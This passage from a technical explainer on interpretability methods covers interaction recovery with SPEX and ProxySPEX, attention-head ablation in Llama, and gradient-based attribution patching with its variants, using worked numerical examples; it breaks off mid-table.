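Once the test questions are fixed, a model's score depends only on which heads are present. We can write it as a sum with one term for each possible combination of heads. Let r be 1 for a head that is removed and 0 for a head that is present. With two heads, the sum is

> score = c₀ + c_A r_A + c_B r_B + c_AB r_A r_B

With nothing removed, the score is 40, so c₀ is 40. Removing A or B alone leaves it at 40, so c_A and c_B are both 0. Removing both gives 0, so c_AB must be −40. This is the Möbius form, and it puts the whole effect in the interaction term. Assuming additivity means setting every term with two or more heads to zero.

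The Fourier form describes the same scores with different building blocks. Let s be +1 for a head that is present and −1 for one that is removed. Then

> score = 30 + 10 s_A + 10 s_B − 10 s_A s_B

With both heads present, this comes to 30 + 10 + 10 − 10 = 40. With one removed it is still 40, and with both removed it is 0. Each coefficient is the average of the four scores after each score is multiplied by the matching product of signs. For the pair, that is (40 − 40 − 40 + 0) / 4 = −10.

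Switching s_A from +1 to −1 changes the second term by 20 points, the same effect that regression gives A at a 50% removal rate. The two agree because the Fourier form weights every subset of heads equally, and the average subset is missing half the heads.

The Möbius form is easier to read, but noise affects it more. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier form for this reason, after an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius form failed in practice. Suppose each measured score has an independent error of about 4 points. The Möbius term for a pair adds and subtracts four scores, so its error is about 8 points. A term for five heads combines 32 scores, so its error is about 23 points. A Fourier coefficient is an average of the scores, so its error shrinks as the number of scores grows. Converting to the Möbius form afterwards is simple. For the pair, multiplying −10 by four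 gives back the −40.

With 96 heads, either form has about 8 × 10²⁸ terms, of which some 65 million involve five heads or fewer. No one can measure them all, so the methods below replace additivity with the weaker assumption that only a few terms are large and that these are of low order, meaning that each involves few parts.

Redundancy can also break this assumption. If any one of ten heads were enough for the task, the Fourier form would split the effect over 1,023 non-constant terms of about 0.04 points each. Masks that remove half the heads at random would remove all ten in only about 1 in 1,000 runs.

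### How SPEX finds interactions without listing them

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, searches for the large Fourier terms using masks with a built-in structure. Kang and colleagues apply it only to inputs, such as words, sentences and patches of an image, but it needs nothing more than parts that a researcher can remove or keep. It works as follows:

1. Draw eight random groups, each containing about half the parts. For every combination of the eight groups, make a mask that keeps the parts belonging to an odd number of the chosen groups. This gives 2⁸ = 256 masks.
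2. Run the model with each mask and compute a Fourier transform of the 256 results. The transform has 256 values, or bins, and each is the sum of a different set of the original terms. If large terms are rare, most bins hold at most one.
3. Choose a set of parts and reverse their status in every mask, so that those present are removed and those removed are restored. Run the model again. A term changes sign if it includes an odd number of the reversed parts. Repeat with other sets until the pattern of sign changes identifies the large term in each bin.
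4. Subtract each identified term from the bins that contain it. A bin that held two large terms may now hold one, which the same procedure can identify. Continue until nothing new appears.

Kang and colleagues do this with three independent random groupings, because two large terms that share a bin in one will probably be in separate bins in another.

The seven heads numbered in binary illustrate the third step. The first reversal covers heads 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. A term for head 6 alone keeps its sign the first time and changes it the second and third times. The term for heads 3 and 5 together does the same, because the first reversal includes both heads and the other two include only one each. The three reversals therefore distinguish single heads from one another but not from pairs.

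SPEX uses more reversals, chosen according to a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code once standard in digital communications. The extra reversals separate such cases and also allow for signs that noise has made unreadable. With the settings Kang and colleagues use, the basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of parts in the term plus the number of misread signs is at most five. A pair can survive three misread signs, while a term with five parts can't survive any. (They also use a more refined decoder that can recover some terms beyond this limit.)

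The number of runs is approximately

> 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(number of parts)

or about 38,000 for 1,000 parts, where a run means putting one masked version of one prompt through the model. Doubling the number of parts adds only 3,840 runs. Earlier methods that list every possible interaction stop being practical at around 20 inputs, so 1,000 is a large advance, but tens of thousands of runs to explain one answer is still a lot.

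One example in *SPEX* is a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP, a standard method that scores each word separately, attributed the errors mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This direct test on the prompt is good evidence that the interaction was real.

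### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by adding a third assumption, hierarchy. Hierarchy means that if a combination of parts has a large Fourier term, smaller combinations of the same parts usually do too.

They tested this on 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They used SPEX to list the largest terms, then removed one part at a time from each term and checked whether the smaller term was also on the list. For example, if the list contains the constant, head 1, head 2 and the pair of heads 1 and 3, the pair scores 50% because head 1 is on the list and head 3 isn't. The average score across the list was consistently above 80%.

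Heads A and B fit this pattern in the Fourier form, where each has a term of its own as large as the pair's. They don't fit it in the Möbius form, where the pair has a term but neither head has one of its own. So whether the score is hierarchical depends partly on the form we write it in.

ProxySPEX runs many trials, removing a random subset of the parts in each one, and records the model's output. Each part is missing in about half the trials. ProxySPEX then fits gradient boosted trees to the results. A decision tree splits the trials by whether one part is present, then splits each branch by another part, and so on, with a predicted output at the end of each branch. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier trees left.

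For A and B, one tree is enough. It splits on A first and predicts 40 if A is present. If A is missing, it splits on B and predicts 40 or 0. To read the interactions off this tree, start from the inner split. With A missing, the prediction is 20 + 20 s_B, and with A present it is 40. The average of the two branches is 30 + 10 s_B. Half the difference between them is 10 − 10 s_B, which we multiply by s_A, the sign for the head at the split. Adding the two pieces gives

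> 30 + 10 s_A + 10 s_B − 10 s_A s_B

which is the Fourier form we found by hand. A computer can do this for thousands of trees without running the language model again. On film reviews and captions, keeping only the largest 200 or so terms lost almost nothing.

Trees find such interactions easily because the first split already helps: the average score is 40 with A present and 20 without it. But if the model succeeded only when exactly one of the two heads was present, splitting on A alone would give the same average score on both sides, so the fitting procedure would not favour that split. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that trees do badly on interactions that have no accompanying lower-order effects.

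On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed roughly 7 to 13 times fewer runs than SPEX for equally faithful explanations. The time savings were smaller, about threefold on one task and fivefold on the other, because fitting the trees also takes time. Butler and colleagues also applied the method to training data, using 300,000 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on random halves of a 50,000-picture dataset. The method picked out near-duplicates, whose joint influence on a prediction was less than the sum of their separate influences.

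The roughly tenfold saving and the 80% figure for hierarchy come from words and image patches, and none of these results concerns internal components. Attention heads could interact quite differently.

### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues ran one experiment on components, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the high-school US history questions from MMLU. They studied three groups of 96 attention heads, from layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16, and 30 to 32. For each group, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions each time. Each evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on one Nvidia H100, so each group took around two and a half hours. Zeroing a group's 96 heads one at a time would have taken under three minutes.

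They then used the results for pruning, which means removing as many heads as possible while keeping accuracy high. They fitted both ProxySPEX and the Lasso to the same kind of random ablations and used each to choose which heads to keep. The table gives ProxySPEX's advantage, apparently over the Lasso, in percentage points on the 111 remaining questions. The last three columns split the fitted model's squared Fourier coefficients by kind of term.

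| Layers | Keeping 50% | Keeping 66% | Keeping 83% | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +11 | +2 | +4 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | +6 | +1 | +5 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | +1 | +3 | +3 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

ProxySPEX did better in all nine comparisons, by an average of 4 points. But all nine use the same 111 questions, and one point is about one question, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, though the 11-point gain is less likely to be.

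Butler and colleagues conclude in their 2026 summary that heads in the early layers contribute largely independently, and that interactions matter more in later layers. However, a high single-head share does not show that heads act independently. The perfectly redundant heads A and B have three equal terms besides the constant, and two of these belong to single heads, so the pair's single-head share is 67%, the same as for the middle layers. The first group of layers also includes those where Bair and colleagues found universal heads, so some of the large single-head effects there may come from the model breaking down in general.

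Part of the interaction within layers may also come from the method. When Butler and colleagues zeroed some of a layer's heads, they scaled up the outputs of the rest to compensate, multiplying them by 32/24 if 24 of 32 heads remained, for example. This makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer are present, which is itself an interaction. They scaled all three groups in the same way, so the scaling alone doesn't explain why the share rises with depth.

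Using accuracy as the score can also create interactions. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 3 above its closest rival and two heads each contribute 2 of that lead. The answer stays correct if either head is removed alone but becomes wrong if both are removed. Measured by accuracy, these heads look exactly like A and B, although their effects on the logit difference simply add. It is therefore worth checking whether an interaction found in accuracy also appears in the logits.

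Finally, the interactions describe the trees, so they describe the network only to the extent that the trees predict it. For the heads, Butler and colleagues report how well pruning worked but not how well the trees predicted unseen ablations. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) measured this in a related method for classifying jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. They fitted a small network to 50,000 perturbations of each jet, which had at most 32 particles, and computed the interactions, again between inputs, from that network's derivatives. The fit explained about 99% of the variation for one design of classifier, but only 85% to 88% for a standard transformer with eight blocks. With the poorer fit, the small network could have missed more interactions or introduced more false ones.

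### When interactions are worth the extra runs

Bair and colleagues argue that they don't need interactions to find the heads behind an ability. They compared their Lasso method with ProxySPEX on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), again in Llama 3.1 8B, by zeroing the five heads that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Evaluations | Heads searched | Fall on word problems | Fall on arithmetic |
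|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | 41.9 points | 61.2 points |
| Lasso | 300 | 1,024 | 41.1 points | 61.2 points |
| Lasso | 100 | 1,024 | 34.1 points | 46.1 points |

The Lasso did as much damage as ProxySPEX with fewer evaluations, while searching over ten times as many heads. But the comparison favours ProxySPEX in one way and the Lasso in another. ProxySPEX had a much easier search because it covered only layers 14 to 16, which happen to contain both of the heads responsible for most of the fall on word problems. But it had only 500 evaluations, a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues used for the same number of heads. In their tests on words and image patches, they used at least 2n log₂(n) masks for n parts, which would be about 1,260 for 96 heads. Bair and colleagues say they used 500 because of limited computing power.

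The Lasso's 41.1 points are also well below the 52 it averaged in Bair and colleagues' other tests with the same number of evaluations, so a difference of 0.8 between the two methods means very little.

The two papers also test different things, and the example of A and B suggests why each paper's test might favour that paper's method. If a third head, C, contributes 15 points whatever the others do, a first-order regression at a 50% removal rate gives A and B 20 points each and C 15. These scores correctly identify A and B as the two heads whose removal does the most damage. They also rank A and B as the best two heads to keep, but that pair scores only 40, because B adds nothing when A is present, while A and C would score 55. A model with an interaction term correctly ranks A and C above A and B.

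Interactions are therefore most useful for pruning, or for explaining how heads work together. A first-order regression may be enough to find a few heads whose removal disables an ability, provided the masks remove enough heads at once to expose backups. At the 2% rate that Bair and colleagues used for word problems, A and B would each get less than a point and almost certainly miss the top five. We can't tell from their experiment how many such pairs exist, because neither the 35-point effect of the two main heads nor the overall fall is evidence about heads that the masks rarely removed together.

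A fairer comparison would give both methods the same heads and masks, then test how well each predicts the effects of new ablations, including ones that remove suspected backups together. Extending it to the whole model would be harder. The most generous rule that Butler and colleagues used for inputs, 8n log₂(n), would require about 82,000 masks for all 1,024 heads. At 1.7 seconds each, that would take 39 hours on one chip, which is practical for short multiple-choice answers but far less so for worked solutions. The bigger obstacle is that the model can't do word problems if either of the two universal heads is missing. If each mask removed half the heads, three quarters of the masks would remove at least one of those two, and those runs would reveal almost nothing about the rest.

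## Scoring every part at once with gradients

Group ablation and interaction recovery both run the model again for every set of components they remove. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, instead estimates the result of activation patching for every component, using two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient computation.

### Replacing the experiment with a slope

Take a prompt pair and one component n. Let f(a) be the score the model would get on prompt x if n's activation were a and every later part recomputed its output. The effect that activation patching measures is then

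> f(n(x′)) − f(n(x))

The second term comes from an ordinary run, but the first takes a new run for each component. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by treating f as a straight line. Near any point, a smooth function changes by about its slope times the distance moved. The slope here is the gradient of the score L with respect to n, so

> estimated effect of n = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient computed on prompt x

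If the activation is a vector, the estimate is the sum of each number's change times its slope. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, which change by 2 and −1 between the Colosseum prompt and the Louvre prompt. If the slopes are −1 and 1, the estimate is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3.

One forward pass on x′ gives n(x′) for every component, and one on x gives n(x). A single backward pass on x, the same computation used to train networks, gives the gradient of the score with respect to every activation. It starts at the score and works back through the layers, using each layer's gradients to compute those of the layer before. Scoring the 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B therefore takes three passes per prompt pair instead of 2.7 billion.

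Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs, but the true effect is the absolute value of the average. A node whose positive and negative effects cancel across pairs can therefore rank high, even if verification then shows that its average effect is near zero.

### Where the straight line fails

Suppose the score is 10σ(a), where a is a single activation and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

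| Patch | Slope at the start | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0.5 to 0 | 2.35 | −1.18 | −1.22 |
| a from 10 to 0 | 0.0005 | −0.005 | −5.00 |
| a from 0 to 10 | 2.50 | +25.00 | +5.00 |

The first estimate is within 4% of the truth. In the second row, the function is saturated, and the curve is so flat at 10 that the estimate is practically zero, although the patch halves the score. The third row reverses that patch, and the estimate is five times too large. Verification would correct the third estimate, because the component would rank near the top, but would probably never reach the second.

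This happens in real attention heads. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the attention weight on that position follows a sigmoid, so a head that attends almost entirely to one token is on the flat part of the curve. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly, while *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

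Some scores make every estimate zero. KL divergence, a common score, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original run. Before any patch, it is at its minimum of zero, so all the slopes are zero too. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore use task-specific scores, such as the logit difference.

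Attribution patching also estimates the effect of a group of components as exactly the sum of their separate estimates, so it can't represent interactions between them. Two redundant heads can both score zero, as they do in one-at-a-time ablation.

### From single components to connections

A score for a head doesn't show which later components use its output. For that, researchers score the edges of the graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC, which tests edges by activation patching:

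1. Start with the whole graph, at the output, and work back towards the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with its value on x′.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from the full model's, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the next edge, leaving out the edges already deleted.

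In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Because ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions in place, it handles redundancy differently from a one-at-a-time ranking. If either A or B is enough, deleting A's edge has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. B's edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but doesn't show that the model has a backup, and which edge remains depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case. They also found that ACDC tends to miss components that work against the correct answer.

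The algorithm tests each edge once, and each test takes at least one forward pass. The number of passes therefore grows roughly quadratically with the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues describe. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but 69 times as many edges, or 2.2 million.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced, scores all the edges with the same three passes that attribution patching uses for nodes. For an edge from u to v,

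> score of the edge = (u's output on x′ − u's output on x) · (gradient of L with respect to v's input)

No further gradients are needed because v's input is the sum of everything that flows into it. A small change to that sum has the same effect whichever edge it comes through, so the same gradient can be used for every edge into v. By the chain rule, a node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. A head with two outgoing edges, scored +3 and −3, would therefore score zero as a node, while the edge scores would show both effects.

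### Cutting a circuit out of the ranking

The scores rank the edges, but a researcher still has to decide which ones make up the circuit. Syed and colleagues keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Using absolute scores retains edges that hurt performance, which are also part of the mechanism.

They compared the results with circuits that people had found by hand for three tasks: greater-than, completing the documentation of a Python function, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model should complete a prompt such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two of the three tasks.

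EAP works despite inaccurate estimates. On the documentation task, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects on average. But ranking edges well enough to separate the important ones is easier than estimating their effects. On the same task, Syed and colleagues did better still by running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remained.

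Keeping only the k highest-scoring edges can leave some nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, delete these nodes, because a node whose inputs all come from x′ carries no information about x. To delete fewer nodes, they build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a path to the output, although some may still have no incoming edges.

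They then test the circuit by running the model on x with every edge outside the circuit carrying its value from x′. If m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on x and b′ its score on x′, then

> faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

A value of 1 means the circuit scores as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on x′. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

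EAP failed this test badly on subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 Small has to choose "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". With 100 or 200 edges, deleting the disconnected nodes left an empty circuit, because EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and the task depends on that edge. A circuit can share most of its nodes with a reference circuit and still fail because it lacks one such edge. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-found nodes had a faithfulness of zero.

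### Four replacements for the gradient

Several later methods keep the difference in activations and change what it is multiplied by. The compute figures in the table are for one prompt pair, with the number of steps each paper recommends.

| Method | What replaces the ordinary gradient | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Nothing | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | The average gradient over 5 blends of the two prompts | About 5 times EAP |
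| EAP-GP | The average gradient over 5 points on a path fitted to the model | Several times EAP-IG |
| RelP | A coefficient from modified rules for passing the score backwards | Same as EAP |
| GIM | A gradient adjusted for interactions in attention, normalisation and multiplication | Same number of passes as EAP |

Hanna and colleagues adapted integrated gradients, a technique for scoring the parts of an input, to create EAP-IG. It blends the token vectors of x and x′ in five proportions and averages the gradients computed at each blend. If a in the saturated example is the input being blended, the five points are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The estimate changes from −0.005 to −2.5, which is still only half the true effect. With 50 points it would be −4.75. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence because most of the blends differ from x.

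Across Hanna and colleagues' six tasks, EAP-IG's scores always correlated above 0.8 with the true effects, and more strongly than EAP's did. But its individual estimates were often no more accurate than EAP's. On IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of around 0.6, while circuits built from true patching effects passed 0.8. A much simpler method, averaging the gradients on x and x′ alone, did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. In the sigmoid example it would give −12.5, which is far too large in magnitude, but consistently inflated scores can still rank edges usefully.

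Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that for one edge in the IOI task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path between the prompts. Their method instead chooses its points by starting at x and moving, at each step, in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on x′. On IOI, with 2.5% of the edges kept, EAP-GP reached 80% faithfulness after 233 seconds of computation, EAP-IG reached 62% after 50 seconds, and EAP reached 57% after 13 seconds. On the greater-than task, EAP already reached 96%, and EAP-GP improved on that by less than four points.

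Flat stretches of the path should contribute almost nothing, because the score hardly changes there. The sigmoid example goes wrong because four of the five points fall where the curve is already nearly flat, and using more points on the straight path would also fix that. Zhang and colleagues gave EAP-IG only five steps, so their comparison doesn't show whether the new path beats a straight one given the same computing time.

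RelP and GIM change the backward pass rather than the points where gradients are computed. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs, with rules meant to keep the total the same. In practice, the rules treat certain quantities as constants, including the factor by which a transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to each component. That factor depends on the whole stream, so an ordinary gradient includes each component's effect on the scale of all the others.

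A second rule deals with activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. The slope there is zero, so attribution patching predicts that changing the input to 0 has no effect, but the output actually rises by 0.28. RelP holds the sigmoid at its current value of 0.22 and uses that as the slope, which gives the correct change of 1.28 × 0.22 = 0.28. This estimate is exact because the replacement value is zero, and it is approximate for other values.

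On IOI prompts, the correlation between estimated and true effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. The improvement was much smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.62. Results from GPT-2 may therefore not carry over to larger models.

GIM (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*) also freezes the rescaling factor and makes two further changes. One corrects double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 × 3 = 12 and the key is 5 × 3 = 15. The product of the query and key is 180, so setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient counts the effects through the query and the key separately, and predicts a fall of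 360. GIM halves this prediction, which gives the correct value of 180. RelP has a similar rule, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it only to multiplications inside the MLP.

The other change concerns redundancy within an attention head. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information, lowering the attention score of one just shifts weight to the other. The output stays the same, so the gradient for each score is close to zero. For the backward pass, GIM recalculates the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even. With attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, a temperature of 2 raises the third token's weight from 0.3% to 3.9%. Lowering the first token's score then shifts some of its weight to the third token, which carries different information, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

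GIM estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together, which differs from the effect of patching one. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a change always reaches all the interacting scores.

On a public benchmark, GIM's circuits averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much of the model's performance they recover, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. Values above 1 mean that a circuit does the task better than the full model, which can happen if it leaves out parts that work against the correct answer. The two methods scored about the same on a second measure, which tests how closely a circuit matches the full model. There is therefore stronger evidence that GIM separates helpful parts from harmful ones than that it reproduces the model's behaviour more closely.

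These variants can disagree a great deal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the components in either method's circuit for a task, 23% were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 56%. Both methods are meant to approximate activation patching, so at least one must often be far off, and a researcher can't tell which without measuring some effects directly.

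### Learning the circuit instead of ranking its parts

Gradients can also search for a whole circuit at once. In this approach, each component or edge gets a gate g between 0 and 1, which blends its values on the two prompts:

> value passed on = g × (value on x) + (1 − g) × (value on x′)

The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the gates, to minimise

> difference between the gated model's output and the full model's + λ × (number of open gates)

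The second term is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. A count changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so these methods use a smooth substitute during training and round each gate to 0 or 1 at the end.

Subnetwork Probing, an earlier method of this kind, puts gates on components such as heads and MLPs. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to compare it with ACDC. Edge Pruning, from 2024, puts a gate on every edge. Its developers ran it on CodeLlama-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter programming model.

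A penalty inside the search can lead to a different circuit from a cut-off applied afterwards. Take the redundant heads A and B again, worth 40 points between them, and the independent head C, worth 15. Attribution patching gives C a score of 15 and A and B zero. A cut-off that keeps one head keeps C, and a looser one admits every head with even a tiny effect before it reaches A or B. Now suppose that each open gate costs 5 points:

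| Open gates | Score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| A and C | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| A and B | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| A only | 40 | 5 | 35 |

The best choices are A and C or B and C, which are equally good. Gradient descent can find one of them even though A and B start with slopes of zero. The penalty starts to close both gates, and as one closes, the other begins to matter, until one of them fully reopens. Like ACDC, the search ends with a working circuit that leaves out the backup head, and small chance differences in training can decide which head is left out.

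Learning a mask takes many training steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and finding a circuit of a different size requires another search with a different λ. EAP can produce circuits of every size from a single ranking of its scores. Partly open gates also put the model into blended states that no prompt produces, so a circuit that works during training may work less well after the gates are rounded.

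The search may also assemble a circuit the model doesn't use. As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran the methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset. Subnetwork Probing still improved its objective on these, especially when closed gates passed on zeros instead of values from x′. They concluded that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. A learned mask can handle redundant heads because it weighs whole combinations, but this also gives the search more freedom to fit the target output through circuits the model doesn't use.

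## Detecting and correcting errors in gradient scores

If a researcher verifies the top of a gradient ranking, each overrated component wastes only one forward pass. The researcher never tests the underrated components, so false negatives are the more serious errors.

Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to compute the scores and then check components in ranked order until all K components with the largest true effects have been found. If ten neurons matter and a method ranks nine of them in the top 12 but the tenth at 5,000, finding nine takes 12 checks and finding all ten takes 5,000. That one bad estimate would barely change the average error over all neurons. Computing the measure requires the true effect of every component, so researchers can use it to compare methods on models where someone has already patched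 every component, but not to decide when to stop checking.

### Saturation, cancellation and AtP\*

AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects two causes of false negatives. One is saturated attention, which leaves the gradient for a head's queries and keys close to zero. AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them:

> estimate = (attention weights after the patch − attention weights before) · ∂L/∂(attention weights)

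If σ(a) in the earlier score 10σ(a) is the attention weight, patching a from 10 to 0 lowers the weight from almost 1 to 0.5. The score changes by 10 per unit of weight, so the estimate is −5.00, which is correct. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of −0.005.

For queries, the new attention weights come from combining the queries from x′ with the keys from x. Each key affects the weights at every later position, but changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, so a short formula gives all the new weights. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the largest open research model tested, this fix accounted for most of the improvement on a prompt pair about which country a city is in.

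Flat regions can hide a few components, and they can also make gradient scores misleading overall. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, found that gradient estimates at convergence correlated negatively with the measured effects of patching. It notes that attribution patching is most reliable when the gradient is reasonably large.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

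The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then combines the absolute values:

> GradDrop score = 1/(L − 1) × sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|

In a model with 11 layers, blocking the later layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other nine gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 0.9) / 10 = 1.09. This is close to the true effect only by chance, since the same neuron in a 41-layer model would score 0.35. That is still over three times the original estimate, which may be enough to put the neuron among those a researcher verifies.

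Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three worst misses that GradDrop repaired among Pythia-12B's neurons. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half that with some reuse of intermediate results. It is most useful for a single prompt pair, because cancellation depends on the prompts and a neuron that an estimate misses on one pair is often detected on others. For averages over many pairs, Kramár and colleagues recommend the query-key fix alone for attention, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

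Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The remaining problems with AtP\* largely disappeared when they required it to find only 90% of the important components instead of all of them, so its false negatives are a small minority. Gradient estimates were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages than on matched prompts. The estimates were noticeably worse at predicting the effects of denoising (restoring a component in a run that lacks the behaviour) on IOI prompts, and the researchers have no satisfactory explanation for this.

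### Bounding what a ranking has missed

Even a corrected ranking can miss nodes with large effects. Kramár and colleagues therefore set aside the top-ranked nodes, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to put an upper limit on any effect the ranking missed.

The subsets yield an estimate for each remaining node by the same subtraction as in subsampling. The test then starts from the assumption that the node has an effect of at least θ and asks whether the data rule this out:

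> t = (θ − |estimate|) / standard error

If the estimate is 0.02 and its standard error is 0.01, an effect of 0.044 or more is implausible at the 99% level. The limit for all the remaining nodes is the smallest θ that the data rule out for every one of them, so the noisiest or largest estimate determines it.

Most runs provide little information about any one node. If each subset includes a node with probability 0.03, it appears in about 300 of 10,000 runs. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. But each run can use a new prompt pair, so the test takes relatively little compute for a large set of prompts. With the top 1,024 nodes set aside, it took far less compute than verifying those nodes on every pair. On a single prompt pair where AtP\* had missed a large effect, the limit settled near that effect fairly early.

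The limit applies to each node's individual effect and assumes that effects are roughly additive. Heads that back each other up barely show up at such low inclusion rates, so the limit can be low even when the method has missed them.

### Curvature and the second-order correction

AtP\* repairs specific faults in the straight-line approximation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* instead adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, whatever causes the curve. If δ is the change in a component's activation, then

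> true effect = gradient estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes. Halving δ cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the remainder to roughly an eighth, so for small patches the quadratic term makes up most of the error.

The full Hessian would be enormous, but the correction needs only its product with δ, called a Hessian-vector product. One backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and δ is a single number, and a second backward pass differentiates that number to give Hδ.

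For large patches, one correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and quadratic term at the start of each. Each step's remainder is K³ times smaller and there are K steps, so the total remainder falls in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, it should be about 25 times smaller.

The paper also defines a reliability score:

> reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient estimate|

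Despite the name, a *high* score means that the estimate is unreliable. A score of 1 means that the first missing term is as large as the estimate itself. The sigmoid example shows what these quantities can and can't do:

| Patch | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | True effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0.5 to 0 | −1.18 | −1.25 | −1.23 | −1.22 | 0.06 |
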